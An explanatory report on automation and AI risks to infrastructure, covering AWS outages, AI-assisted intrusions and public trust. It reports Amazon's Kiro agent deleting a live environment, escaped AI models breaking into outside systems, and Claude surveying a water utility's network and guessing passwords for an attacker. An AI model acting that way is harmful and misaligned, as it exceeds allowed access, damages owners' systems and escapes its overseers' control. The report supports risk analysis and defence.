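The data centres that disconnected from Virginia's grid in July 2026 followed settings that engineers had chosen in advance. Other software makes new decisions all day. It estimates how much water a town will need, adjusts equipment, and routes internet traffic around broken machines. It also repairs faults, usually faster than staff could. When a repair goes wrong, staff have to restore a system they seldom run by hand.

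### Where the software acts

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* describes how AI is entering this work. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published it in December 2025 with eight partner agencies from the United States and six other countries. Its examples cover everything in this table except cloud services.

| What the software does | Example | Who or what acts on the result |
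|---|---|---|
| Forecasts | Predicts which machines will need maintenance | Staff, who plan ahead |
| Advises | Spots early signs of a fault and alerts the control room | The operator on duty |
| Controls equipment | A small trained model inside a controller balances loads | The equipment, at once |
| Changes cloud services | Rewrites network addresses, code or settings | Other software, often at once |

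CISA gives no figures for how common these uses are, and its examples mix established uses with potential ones. It reports that engineers have used statistical models in infrastructure for many years, commonly for forecasting, but that only "some" modern equipment runs trained models inside its controllers. Companies mostly use large language models in business offices, where the models may process data copied from the control network.

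Cloud services routinely use automation. One database service at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, keeps hundreds of thousands of address records, far too many for staff to update by hand.

### How a failure unfolds

Suppose a town's water company replaces its fixed pump rules with a model trained on three years of readings, during which no large main burst. When a main bursts one night, flow rises and pressure falls, which in the training data always meant that people were using more water. The model therefore runs every pump, refilling a tank that is draining into the street through the broken main.

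A fixed limit used to stop the pumps after an hour of unusual flow, but it caused so many needless stops that the company let the model override it. The operator sees the pumps at full power and assumes there is a reason, since the model has nearly always been right. By the time she doubts the model, the works has little treated water left. She has to find and close the right valves by hand, which she last did in training. Residents then wait while staff repair the main, refill the tank and flush the pipes.

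The burst would have done some damage anyway. The rest of the damage resulted from the gap in the training data, the permission to override the limit, the operator's trust in the model and her lack of practice. The company could have fixed any of these beforehand, and the permission would probably have been the cheapest.

Operators can also trust software too little. For example, a monitoring model might check a plant every hour, catching 99% of faults and wrongly flagging 1% of normal hours. If a fault is present in one hour out of 1,000, the model will raise about 99 correct alarms and 999 false ones over 100,000 hours, so only about 9% of its alarms will be real. An operator who has learned to dismiss alarms may well dismiss a real one. CISA warns that false alarms distract operators and lead to further errors, and it advises companies to compare the number of false alarms with the number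 of real faults.

### What automation does to operators

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the operator's difficulty in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate a plant partly because they consider people unreliable, then leave operators the tasks that the designers couldn't work out how to automate. Operators have to watch for faults and take over when one appears, but people's attention fades within about half an hour when they watch a screen on which almost nothing happens. Their manual skills also decline without use, yet they need more skill than before because they take over only when something unusual has gone wrong. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need an operator to step in, may need the greatest investment in training.

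Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) measured it in *Automation Bias in Mammography* by asking 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms, each with a suggestion that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers deliberately made 12 of the last 40 suggestions wrong. The least experienced radiologists chose the right category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and about 20% of the time when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were about 82% and 46%.

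There is also some evidence that people lose skills when they rely on automation. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied endoscopists at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find precancerous growths in the bowel. In colonoscopies done without AI, the doctors found such growths in about 28% of patients before the centres introduced it and about 22% afterwards. The study was observational, so something else may have contributed to the drop.

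Control-room operators can often see within minutes whether a decision has worked, unlike doctors reading scans, so the numbers shouldn't be applied to a power grid. The mechanism probably still applies, though, which means that better software can leave more errors uncorrected. If a system errs in 1% of its actions and the operator catches 80% of the errors, 0.2% of actions go wrong. If a new version errs in only 0.5% of its actions, but the operator relaxes and catches half of the errors, the figure rises to 0.25%.

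In 2003, FirstEnergy's alarm system failed, and the company's operators took the lack of alarms to mean that the grid was fine.

### AWS, October 2025: two copies of one program

On the night of 19 October 2025, an automated system at AWS erased the network address of one of the company's databases, according to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*. Nothing in the summary involves AI.

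Computers find each other on the internet through the Domain Name System (DNS), which turns names into numerical addresses. AWS uses two programs, the Planner and the Enactor, to keep the addresses for its DynamoDB database service up to date. The Planner regularly produces a plan listing the machines that should receive traffic. Three copies of the Enactor, in separate locations, each pick up the latest plan and apply it. AWS runs three so that the others can carry on if one fails.

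The failure needed an unlucky sequence:

1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the one in use, then ran into unusually long delays.
2. Meanwhile the Planner produced many newer plans, and another Enactor put one of them into effect.
3. The slow Enactor reached the database's main address for the region and replaced the new plan with its old one. It had made its check only at the start, and by now the result was out of date.
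4. The other Enactor began its routine clean-up and deleted the old plan, which was now the one in use.

The address record was left empty. No Enactor could apply a new plan because the active one was gone, so staff had to repair the record by hand. Running three independent Enactors protected AWS against a crash in any of them, but it also let them interfere with each other.

Engineers identified the problem within 50 minutes and restored the addresses at 2:25 a.m. Pacific time, a little over two and a half hours after the failure began. The disruption continued until 2:20 p.m., so the original fault lasted for less than a fifth of that time.

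Much of the remaining time was spent clearing a queue in the program that manages the physical servers on which AWS starts customers' virtual machines. The program needs a current "lease" on each server, and the leases had been expiring while the database was unreachable. When the database came back, the program tried to renew a huge number of leases at once, and its attempts timed out before it could finish.

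Such a queue can stop completing requests altogether. Suppose a program handles 100 requests a second, each request expires after 60 seconds, and 20,000 arrive together. The program completes 6,000 in the first minute. The other 14,000 expire and are sent again, behind the expired originals. If the program spends as long on an expired request as on a live one, it needs 140 seconds to clear the originals. By then the new requests have expired too, so the program keeps running at full speed without completing any more requests.

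AWS had no established procedure for recovering from this. At 4:14 a.m. its engineers limited new work and began restarting the program's machines, which emptied the queues, and by 5:28 the leases were back. But new virtual machines still had to wait for their network settings, which were also backlogged. Automatic health checks tested some of these machines before their settings arrived, marked them as faulty and took working capacity out of service. This made the shortage worse, as the protective relays had in Spain. Engineers switched off part of the health-check automation at 9:36.

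Thousands of websites and apps, including Signal and Snapchat, crashed or slowed down, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *How AWS deals with a major outage*. The newsletter complains that AWS never explained why the repair took so long, and repeats The Register's claim that experienced staff had left and taken their knowledge with them. The complaint is a little harsh, since AWS does describe each stage of the recovery, but AWS doesn't address the fair question of whether more experienced staff would have been faster.

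AWS turned off the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it could fix the fault. It also planned to limit how much capacity failed health checks can remove, and to test how the lease program recovers.

### AWS, December 2025: a coding agent

Two months later, in mid-December, AWS had a much smaller interruption that did involve AI. Engineers let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, make changes to a system that customers used. Kiro's solution was to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* relays this account from the *Financial Times*, which cited four people familiar with the matter. The newspaper also reported that AWS gave its AI tools the same permissions as the engineer using them, and that the engineers hadn't needed a second person's approval, which such changes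 normally require.

Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". The event affected only Cost Explorer, which shows customers their spending, in one of the company's 39 regions. No customer had contacted Amazon about it. The engineer's role had broader permissions than expected, and Amazon argued that the same thing could have happened with any tool or a manual change.

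The two accounts are mostly compatible, because the newspaper's sources described what the agent did and Amazon explained why it was able to do it. In its published reply, Amazon doesn't deny that Kiro deleted the environment. The deletion required both the agent's decision and a role that permitted it.

The accounts conflict over how long the event lasted, which Amazon called "brief" without giving a duration. They also disagree about whether the AI mattered. Amazon told the *Financial Times* it was "a coincidence that AI tools were involved". That would be true only if an engineer with the same permissions had been about as likely to delete a live system to fix it. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but it gave no figures. It also said Kiro asks for authorisation before acting unless a user changes the setting, so either someone approved the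 deletion or someone had removed the need for approval. A senior AWS employee's remark that engineers let the agent work "without intervention" suggests that approval was no longer required.

After the event, AWS made peer review mandatory for access to live systems. A company would want a second reviewer whether or not a user was at fault, though The Decoder thinks the rule fits poorly with the claim of user error. The Stack's better objection is that Amazon didn't say who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers access by an agent.

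The *Financial Times* also reported a second incident, involving another Amazon tool, but Amazon called the claim that this incident had affected AWS "entirely false". The dispute resumed in March 2026, when Amazon's shopping site had four serious incidents in a week. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) linked one of them to inaccurate advice that an AI agent had taken from an old wiki. Fortune (2026) reported that internal documents first listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents", but that someone removed the reference before a meeting on the subject. Amazon said that only one incident had involved AI and that AI had not caused it. The deletion casts some doubt on Amazon's account, though the early draft may have been wrong.

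Public reports suggest that agents damage their owners' systems fairly often. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, by Cyera, a security company that sells protection against such damage, counts 188 cases with no attacker involved. According to RIAMO's *ИИ-агенты навредили компаниям в 188 случаях без взлома*, a Russian news summary, Cyera reviewed 7,246 public reports from September 2023 to May 2026 and found 344 that concerned companies. It confirmed real damage in 137 of them, and the agent deleted data in 65 of those. These figures can't give a failure rate because nobody knows how many agent tasks ended without trouble.

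### The official guidance, tested on the two cases

In its voluntary guidance, CISA asks companies to understand AI's particular risks, consider whether they need AI, set up governance and testing, and build in oversight and failsafes. CISA is firmest about large language models, which it says "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in operational technology.

Neither AWS system was operational technology, so the guidance can only be tested on them by analogy, though CISA says companies may also apply it to conventional automation.

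| Recommendation | October 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| A person approves critical actions | Impractical, because address records change too often | Would probably have stopped the deletion |
| Set limits on safe behaviour | A rule against emptying a live address record would have prevented the first failure | A block on deleting live systems would have prevented it |
| Test away from live systems first | Could easily have missed such a rare clash of timing | The agent could have tried its fix on a copy |
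| Log the AI under its own identity | Not relevant | Would have separated the agent's actions from the engineer's |
| Plan how to bypass and replace a failed system | Would have shortened the recovery | Unclear, since Amazon hasn't described the recovery |

Fixed limits work best because they hold however fast the software acts and don't depend on anyone's attention. But they only prevent dangerous actions that somebody thought of beforehand.

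Human approval suits rare and irreversible actions. Cyera estimates that it would have prevented most of the 344 company cases, but that assumes people read what they approve, and the mammography experiment gives reason to doubt that they do. To guard against over-reliance, CISA recommends that staff keep up their manual skills and learn to check an AI system's output against other evidence, such as a separate temperature sensor or the vibration of a machine. It doesn't say how often they should practise. CISA also cautions that when AI controls equipment directly, a problem can escalate before the operator notices it.

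Failsafes should return a process to conventional automation or manual control when the AI fails, but conventional automation can also fail, as it did in October 2025.

AI agents could also cause problems when a service returns after an outage. After a Microsoft 365 outage on 12 and 13 November 2026, which Microsoft said was not an AI-agent incident, the council in Hamilton, New Zealand, kept its online counters closed through the weekend and reopened them one at a time after checks. Eurasia Review's *The Cloud Is Back, Who Lets The AI Act Again?*, an opinion piece, warns that an agent might instead retry every unfinished task as soon as the connection came back and order the same supplies twice. It recommends that agents prepare such actions but not carry them out until a person has confirmed which ones already went through. The scenario is hypothetical, but AWS's lease program showed that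 mass retries can cause harm even without duplicate orders.

### Whether an AI controller has caused a physical outage

It is hard to find a reliably attributed case of an AI controller shutting down a power grid, a water supply or another physical network. Some may have occurred without becoming public, since a company may have little reason to publicise one.

People are now quick to suspect AI when infrastructure fails. On 13 November 2026, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped departures across the country for more than four hours, and reporters asked whether its new AI system, SMART, was responsible. *FAA Rules Out SMART AI System as Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop* (Ryan, 2026) reports Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy's answer that SMART only makes recommendations to air traffic controllers and has no connection to the main systems they use. Duffy spoke that evening,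 before investigators had established the cause, but the lack of a connection is a stronger reason to rule out SMART than a general assurance would be.

Later testimony supported him. According to Travel Noire's *FAA Reveals How A Technology Failure In Arkansas Grounded Flights Nationwide*, FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford told Congress on 1 December that the trouble had started with a router installation in El Dorado, Arkansas. A technician from the contractor L3Harris went ahead without knowing that the main fibre-optic line was defective, which sent excessive traffic through a backup copper line. Older equipment then became unstable under about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds. The failure affected 17 of the country's 22 regional control centres. L3Harris blamed an incompatibility between two types of router, and neither explanation involves AI.

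Robotaxis are the closest thing to a confirmed example. AI controls those vehicles, but when some of them stopped, they obstructed parts of a road network without shutting the whole network down. The stoppages in San Francisco in December 2025 also followed a power cut.

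## How AI changes attacks on infrastructure

On the night of 11 October 2026, intruders took over refrigeration controllers at about 700 French food businesses, mostly supermarkets, and raised the temperature. At least 15 fires broke out. People speculated that Iran, Russia or AI was involved, according to The Straits Times' *France accuses Iran of being behind supermarket refrigerator hacks*. France has since blamed Iran, but nobody has confirmed that AI played any part. There is better evidence that AI helps intruders earlier in an attack, when they are looking for a way in.

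### From an office computer to a lasting outage

Hacking into a water company's office network usually doesn't affect the water supply. To cut off a town's water, an intruder would have to get from the office network into the control system, understand the pumps well enough to make them fail, and then stop staff from restoring the supply.

| Stage | What stands in the way | Evidence that AI makes it cheaper |
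|---|---|---|
| Enter the office network | Passwords, software updates, staff who spot fake emails | Fair: analysts report AI-written phishing messages and malware |
| Find the computers that lead to the control system | Knowing what industrial equipment looks like | Good, but from one Mexican case |
| Get into the control system | Separation from the office network and the internet | Some: attackers aim AI-written programs at exposed controllers, but the best-documented attempt failed |
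| Change what the equipment does | Knowledge of the physical process, alarms, safety devices | Suspected, not confirmed |
| Keep the service down | Repair crews, spare parts, manual operation | None in these cases |

Mint's *Iranian are weaponizing ChatGPT and Gemini for cyberattacks* takes its evidence on phishing from the *Financial Times*. An attacker can skip the first two stages if the controller itself is on the internet, as many of the French controllers were.

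Making the early stages of an attack easier increases the risk even if the later stages stay hard. Suppose each of the five stages independently has a 50% chance of success. The whole attack then has a 0.5⁵, or about 3%, chance of succeeding. If AI raises the chance at the first two stages to 90%, the overall chance rises to 0.9² × 0.5³, or about 10%. If each attempt also takes so much less work that the attacker tries 1,000 utilities instead of 100, the expected number of successes rises from about 3 to about 100.

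A state agency that already got through the early stages 95% of the time wouldn't benefit from the same help. An attacker with no chance at the last stage would break in much more often but still cause no lasting outages.

### A water utility in Mexico

Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unknown attacker broke into several Mexican government organisations, including the water and drainage utility for the Monterrey area. Researchers at Gambit Security recovered the attacker's materials and asked Dragos, a company that protects industrial systems, to help examine the attack on the utility. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* describes more than 350 files, most of them malicious programs that AI had written.

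The attacker used Anthropic's model Claude to plan the intrusion and write the tools, and OpenAI's GPT models to process the data the tools collected. Once inside the office network, the attacker told Claude to survey it. Claude identified a server that linked the offices to the control system. It rated the server a valuable target, even though the attacker had shown no earlier interest in industrial equipment and knew little about it. Claude then tried to log in with a long list of likely passwords. None worked, and Dragos found no sign that the attacker ever reached the control system.

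According to Dragos, AI cut the time needed to develop the tools from days or weeks to hours. The baseline is how long such work usually takes, since nobody ran the same intrusion without AI. The techniques were already public, and the models contributed nothing new specific to industrial equipment.

Dragos says that it hasn't seen attackers use autonomous AI to disrupt infrastructure, and that some public discussion has amplified fear and hype. The company sells network monitoring and concludes that utilities need more of it, but it would have left those statements out if it wanted only to frighten customers.

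OpenAI told Infosecurity Magazine that the attacker had carried out the campaign with other companies' models and used GPT-4.1 to analyse and summarise stolen content (*OpenAI and Anthropic LLMs Used in Critical Infrastructure Cyber-Attack, Warns Dragos*). OpenAI has banned the accounts.

For a small utility, the worrying part is that an intruder who came for customer records may now notice the pumps.

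### The August 2026 advisory

The NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA warned in *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026) that attackers were using AI to write programs that looked like ordinary monitoring tools but exploited known weaknesses in Siemens industrial controllers at American sites. The main targets were in energy, water, food, chemicals, manufacturing and commercial buildings.

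The programs could read a controller's data and change it. The agencies judged that the attackers were probably studying their targets and testing their tools to prepare for later disruption. The agencies didn't report an outage or name the attackers. They wrote that AI dramatically reduces the expertise and time such programs require, but gave no measurements.

Later findings point towards Iran but don't settle who was responsible. French investigators blame the refrigeration attack on Shahid Kaveh, an Iranian military unit, and say it has had programs that can control Siemens and Rockwell equipment since June 2024, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *La France accuse l'Iran d'avoir saboté les frigos de 700 supermarchés* (2026). Other groups may have such programs too.

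In November the threat-intelligence company Recorded Future reported that a group that probably belongs to Shahid Kaveh had moved from personal chatbot accounts to AI tools on its own servers. IntelFusions' *Iranian OT hackers add AI to their attack workflow* (2026) adds that the group was still targeting industrial controllers on 30 October. Recorded Future also counted nearly 3,000 servers running ARTEX, twice as many as a month earlier. ARTEX is an openly available AI agent that carries out break-ins largely on its own. The server count doesn't measure how many break-ins succeeded.

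The same hackers have also gone beyond reconnaissance, tampering with the safety logic of controllers in attacks on American water and British energy companies and so weakening alarms. YAC News' *Iran-linked hackers target U.S. water and UK energy infrastructure* (2026) attributes this finding to a 30 November report by the research team Unit 42. Such tampering is more dangerous than a stolen password because operators may not learn of a fault until it has done damage. However, the tampering isn't evidence that AI helped.

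### The French refrigerators

Jeremy Beziaud, who manages a supermarket in Normandy, arrived on the morning of 12 October to find freezers heating at 40°C. He threw out €3,000 worth of food, according to The Business Times' *French supermarket hack exposes cyber vulnerabilities in retail*. Hackers had triggered long defrost cycles through controllers that let contractors monitor refrigerators remotely.

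One supermarket owner estimated the national cost at tens of millions of euros. If each of the 700 sites had lost as much food as Beziaud's, food losses would have totaled only about €2 million, so either many sites lost far more or damaged equipment accounted for much of the cost. The attackers also hit several small hydroelectric plants, with "moderate effects", according to MTPR's *France accuses Iran of cyber 'sabotage' in fridge attacks* (2026).

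France has about 10,000 supermarkets, so shoppers could go elsewhere. The finance minister told Parliament that food supplies were not at risk, according to Hindustan Times' *Cyberattack targets refrigerators at French supermarkets*.

Experts thought the attack had been easy. Danfoss, the Danish company that made many of the controllers, said that most of the affected ones were old models that no longer received updates. Ken Munro of the security firm Pen Test Partners thought it could easily have been "kids messing around", and doubted that a state would limit its attack to some of France's fridges, according to The Korea Times' *Investigators hunt French supermarket fridge hackers, no claim of responsibility* (2026).

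On 9 November France blamed Shahid Kaveh, citing the computers used in the attack, its resemblance to the unit's earlier intrusions, and traces of Farsi. Iran denied involvement, according to UA.News' *France links attack on supermarket freezers to Iran*. If France is right, Munro was wrong about the culprit but may still have been right about the skill required, since a state has no reason to use a difficult method when an easy one works.

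The evidence on AI has changed little since October. A week after the attack, Arab 48's *التحقيقات تكشف تفاصيل حادثة اختراق 700 متجر في فرنسا* (2026) reported that no evidence confirmed that AI was used. Recorded Future has not independently tied the group it tracks to the refrigerators. *Iran's hackers are gearing up for AI-powered disruption* (Sabin, 2026) reported evidence that Iranian hackers were using AI for attacks on infrastructure. The Israeli news site Ynet, which summarised the article on 3 December, added that researchers had found possible links between the hackers' tools and servers running Claude. Nobody has shown that the hackers used Claude in the attacks, and Ynet concluded that the extent of AI's role was still unclear.

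An Israeli security expert told the American broadcaster NPR that he believed AI had helped the attackers learn quickly how to disrupt refrigeration. That would be an example of AI making a later stage of an attack easier, but it is one person's judgement.

### What tests can measure

Researchers can test a model's hacking skill directly instead of reconstructing what an attacker did. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models, found that Anthropic's Mythos succeeded on 73% of expert-level hacking tasks, according to CSIS's *How the U.S. Can Survive a Large-Scale AI Cyberattack*.

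A real attack requires many such tasks in sequence. If an intrusion needed seven of them and each succeeded independently 73% of the time, the intrusion would succeed 11% of the time. A model that can retry failed tasks would succeed more often. Against a real utility, it might succeed less often, because a failed attempt can alert staff, who then block its access.

A simulated network also leaves out much of what makes infrastructure hard to disrupt. It may have no defenders who respond, and a test that ends when the model takes over a computer can't show how the attack would affect a town's water supply. An engineer might notice the water pressure falling and start a pump by hand. Adding an industrial controller would help, but the simulation would still need a realistic physical process and people trying to keep it running.

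Security companies' tests are weaker evidence, because the companies choose what to test and profit from alarming results. Claroty, which protects industrial systems, found flaws in a Danfoss refrigeration controller through research that took about half a year, according to Ynet. N1's *Koliko je ranjiva opskrba hranom* reports that Claroty later said AI had reproduced them in 28 minutes for six dollars.

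The comparison probably exaggerates how much time AI saves. Claroty already knew that the flaws existed and roughly what a correct answer looked like, whereas the original researchers might have found nothing. The result is more relevant to known flaws, because an operator who takes a year to install a fix is in much more danger if an attacker can work out how to exploit the flaw in an afternoon. But investigators haven't linked the model Claroty studied to the French attack.

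### A $100 billion attack on the power grid

GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI policy, estimates in *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* that a cyberattack would have to leave around 100 million people without power for roughly a week to cause $100 billion in economic damage. That is about 10,000 times more disruption than any cyberattack on a grid has caused.

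Multiplying people by days gives 700 million person-days without power. The Iberian blackout of 2025 cut off about 55 million people for at most 16 hours, or no more than 37 million person-days. The attacker would have to cause roughly 20 times as much disruption as that blackout, mostly by keeping the power off for longer.

GovAI examined two ways to cause such a long blackout. Attackers could physically damage essential grid equipment, or trigger a cascade and then keep interfering with the recovery. GovAI found no single technical obstacle that AI might remove. The main constraint seems to be organisation, since attackers would have to coordinate many different skills against dozens to hundreds of targets.

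The French attack reached about 700 sites in one night, so the number of targets can't be the only difficulty. Many of those sites had similar controllers, so much the same change would overheat a refrigerator at each one. The grid attack GovAI describes would need a variety of skills, and then days of work against engineers trying to restore power. If AI agents could adapt an attack to each site without a team of specialists, the constraint GovAI describes would weaken. The Mexican case is a small step in that direction, because Claude supplied industrial knowledge that the attacker lacked.

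#### Lloyd's scenario

In 2015 the insurance market Lloyd's of London and the University of Cambridge's Centre for Risk Studies published a similar scenario, *Business Blackout*, in which hackers cut power to 93 million people across 15 US states and Washington, D.C. Insurance Journal reported that the attack would cost the US economy an estimated $243 billion, and more than $1 trillion in the most extreme version. Insurers would pay between $21.4 billion and $71.1 billion of that.

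| | GovAI | Lloyd's, main version | Lloyd's, extreme version |
|---|---|---|---|
| People without power | About 100 million | 93 million | 93 million or more |
| Economic loss | $100 billion | $243 billion | Over $1 trillion |
| Loss per person affected | About $1,000 | About $2,600 | Up to about $11,000 |

GovAI's scenario and the main Lloyd's version affect almost the same number of people, so the difference in cost must come from longer outages or a higher cost per day without power. At GovAI's implied rate of about $143 per person per day, a loss of $2,600 per person would take 18 days.

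Lloyd's was also asking what insurers would owe if the attack succeeded, while GovAI was asking what attackers would need to succeed. In the Lloyd's scenario, the hackers only have to take down 10% of the generators they target, according to CFR, an American foreign-policy think tank. They would still have to get into many different power stations beforehand, although the 10% figure makes the attack sound easier than it does in GovAI's analysis.

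#### Why GovAI prefers a lower threshold

AI developers use capability thresholds to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. GovAI argues that the ability to help carry out a grid attack causing $100 billion in damage would be a poor threshold for costly safeguards against such attacks. A model that let low-skilled attackers do this much damage would probably pose more serious risks in other areas too. The most capable states may already be able to carry out such an attack, but the prospect of retaliation seems to deter them outside active conflict. It is therefore unclear how making the attack easier for them would affect the risk.

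A $10 billion attack appears qualitatively easier, so help from AI is more likely to determine whether it succeeds. At the same cost per person-day, it would need about 70 million person-days, roughly twice the total for the Iberian blackout. Cyberattacks have already caused losses this large by other means. The NotPetya malware did more than $10 billion in damage and halted the shipping company Maersk for a week, according to BlueDot Impact's *How AI could enable critical infrastructure collapse*.

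*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) includes a smaller scenario in which retaliation also matters. A highly capable attacker prepares to cut power to about a million customers during a future crisis. The attacker wants to cause billions of dollars in losses, but not so much damage that the United States would be certain to retaliate.

War weakens the argument from retaliation, which GovAI's wording allows for. The United States and Iran have been at war since February 2026, and hundreds of shops in France, which isn't a party to the war, still lost food. In March, *US grid grows more vulnerable to cyberattacks* (McDonnell, 2026) reported that the American grid had so far avoided a large-scale breach. Reuters lists attacks since then on water plants and on ships bound for the United States. Attacks on smaller, easier targets seem to be the more immediate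 danger, which supports GovAI's preference for a lower threshold.

### Break-ins that nobody ordered

In 2026 AI agents also broke into real organisations that nobody had told them to attack. OpenAI's escaped models broke into Hugging Face in July. In October, Rediff News' *Cyberattacks result in food spoilage across European supermarkets* mentioned another breach by OpenAI, of an Australian health department's website in September.

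Developers test an agent's hacking skill by giving it a goal and a practice network to attack. If that network isn't fully sealed off, the agent may break into other people's computers to reach its goal, even without intending harm. A hospital whose records system fails as a result has to turn patients away, just as it would after a criminal attack.

These cases resemble both accidents and attacks. Unlike Amazon's coding agent, which had permission to change the system it deleted, the escaped models entered systems without permission. Their victims had to defend against skilled intrusions but had no enemy to deter or negotiate with. It is mostly up to the developer to prevent such cases, by disconnecting the practice network from the internet and watching the agent closely enough to stop it.

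Neither target ran pumps or power lines, so the cases aren't evidence that a runaway agent could cause an outage. But they make attacks harder to interpret. In October Varun Chandrasekaran, a computer engineer at the University of Illinois, said the French attack might have been an AI laboratory's experiment. France's later findings make that unlikely, but a few years earlier most investigators wouldn't have had to consider it.

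### Whether defenders gain more

Defenders can examine their own software and network plans, which attackers have to discover piece by piece, and can fix flaws before anyone else finds them. AI lets them search far more code than their staff could read. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) proposes that AI developers also give defenders a head start. A US executive order of 2 June 2026 created a channel for infrastructure operators and AI companies to work on fixing flaws before attackers use them. It also asked federal agencies to help rural hospitals and local utilities get AI security tools, according to S&P Global.

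*Tipping the Scales* (2025) argues that cost may still favour attackers. The most capable models are expensive to run, and a defender has to protect every system while an attacker can pick a few. If a thorough AI inspection costs $1,000 per system, a utility with 1,000 systems would spend $1 million, while an attacker could inspect ten of them for $10,000. But the defender needs to inspect each system only once for any given flaw, and a manufacturer can do this for all its customers.

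Flaws in industrial equipment are harder to fix once found. Operators often can't shut down a machine to update it without interrupting a service, and some contracts require them to leave it online so that the supplier can maintain it remotely. Old controllers may get no updates at all. After the French attack, Reuters found at least 4,500 Danfoss control pages visible on the internet, and only a small minority of the exposed systems seemed to run the latest software.

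AI could help both manufacturers and attackers and still leave operators worse off. In an invented example, a researcher publishes a flaw. Without AI, the manufacturer needs 30 days to write a fix and attackers need 60 days to exploit the flaw. With AI, the manufacturer needs 3 days and attackers need 1, so attacks can start two days before a fix exists.

| How long operators take to install the fix | Days exposed without AI | Days exposed with AI |
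|---|---|---|
| 180 days, at the next planned shutdown | 150 | 182 |
| 14 days | 0 | 16 |

In the first row, the manufacturer works ten times faster, but operators still wait for the shutdown, so attackers gain a month. In the second row, operators used to be safe because they finished before the attackers did, and now they aren't. AI would favour the defenders if the manufacturer found the flaw first and customers installed the fix before anyone published the flaw. That is much easier with a cloud service than with a pump controller, so an overall judgement about whether AI favours attackers or defenders may be wrong for both systems.

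In the meantime, operators of old equipment can better protect it by taking controllers off the public internet and adding alarms that an intruder can't switch off. On 2 November, during a second wave of attacks on European refrigeration, intruders breached a supplier and reached cold rooms at three French blood banks. TechRadar's *Hackers target French blood banks in latest freezer attack* relays a report that they tried to raise freezer temperatures from −30°C to 110°C.

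The blood service's own monitoring system raised the alarm, and staff moved the blood to other facilities. None was lost, according to Help Net Security's *Cyberattack hits French blood banks* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Hackers target French blood service fridges following supermarket attacks* reports that the supplier's monitoring had missed the problem. The blood service's alarm worked without anyone knowing who the attackers were, which flaw they had used or whether AI had helped them. Saving the blood also required staff who were ready to respond and other cold storage.

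## How public bodies lose trust when machines decide

Appeals, ombudsmen and courts provide independent checks on public bodies' decisions. In 2015 Australia's welfare agency began using an automated process to demand money that hundreds of thousands of people didn't owe, and none of these checks stopped it for about four years. Nobody had attacked the agency, and its software worked as officials had specified.

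### How trust forms

Researchers often explain trust between colleagues in terms of three qualities: ability, benevolence and integrity. In a public body, these correspond roughly to competence, fairness and honesty. Someone who claims a benefit wants the office to pay the right amount, treat her like other claimants and tell the truth about how it decided.

People affected by an automated decision can seldom judge the system for themselves. Knowles and Richards (2021), in *The Sanction of Authority*, argue that people therefore trust the safeguards around a system instead of assessing each part of it. A patient doesn't look up her surgeon's exam results, because she assumes that a licensing body has checked them and would strike off a dangerous surgeon. On this view, a way to contest errors matters even to people who never use it. If officials can break the rules without consequences, the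 rules no longer reassure anyone.

Staff who meet the public also affect trust, since they are the only part of the institution that most people see. A claimant has much more reason to trust an office when a clerk can explain a refusal and how to appeal than when she gets a letter from an automated system.

Knowles and Richards rely on sociological theory, not experiments. Stephan Grimmelikhuijsen tested a related idea in *Explaining Why the Computer Says No* (2023), using invented cases of a refused visa and suspected welfare fraud. Explaining the algorithm's decision raised trust more than making the algorithm open to inspection, though the effects differed between the cases.

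### What surveys measure

Most surveys ask people how much they trust an institution. The OECD uses a scale from 0 to 10 and counts answers of 6 or more as high or moderately high trust. Gallup (2026), the American polling company, offers "a great deal", "quite a lot", "some" or "very little" confidence, and counts only the first two.

| Survey | Who answered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| OECD, mostly September to November 2025 | Adults in 33 member countries | 40% trust their national government; 43% have low or no trust |
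| Partnership for Public Service, spring 2026 | Americans | 27% trust the federal government |
| Gallup, June 2026 | Americans | On average, 27% have confidence in each of 14 institutions |
| Gallup World Poll, 2025 | Adults in 136 countries | Median confidence is 52% for courts, 50% for national governments and 49% for honest elections |

The first row comes from the OECD's *Drivers of trust over time* (2026) and the second from the Partnership for Public Service's *How trust in the U.S. government compares with democracies*, which used the OECD's question. The two American figures of 27% match by coincidence. Gallup's figure excludes people with "some" confidence in the courts, who might well have chosen a 6 on the OECD's scale.

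People tend to trust the police, courts and civil service much more than they trust national governments, according to the OECD's *Trust steadies but people still do not feel heard* (2026). A benefits office could therefore lose a lot of trust without much effect on the headline figure for trust in the national government.

None of these questions measures what people do. Someone may tell a pollster that she distrusts the tax authority and still declare every dollar. Another person may say he trusts it but keep copies of every letter in case the office makes a mistake.

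### Why a falling trend doesn't identify the cause

Americans' confidence in their institutions is one percentage point above the record low of 2023, according to Gallup's *Confidence in U.S. Institutions Remains Near All-Time Low*. It also fell sharply in the early 1980s, the early 1990s and the mid-2000s, long before chatbots were widely used. Gallup's explanations include recessions, the Iraq War, abuse by clergy and growing political polarisation. Confidence now depends heavily on who is president. Republicans are 13 points more confident than Democrats on average, and 70 points more confident in the presidency.

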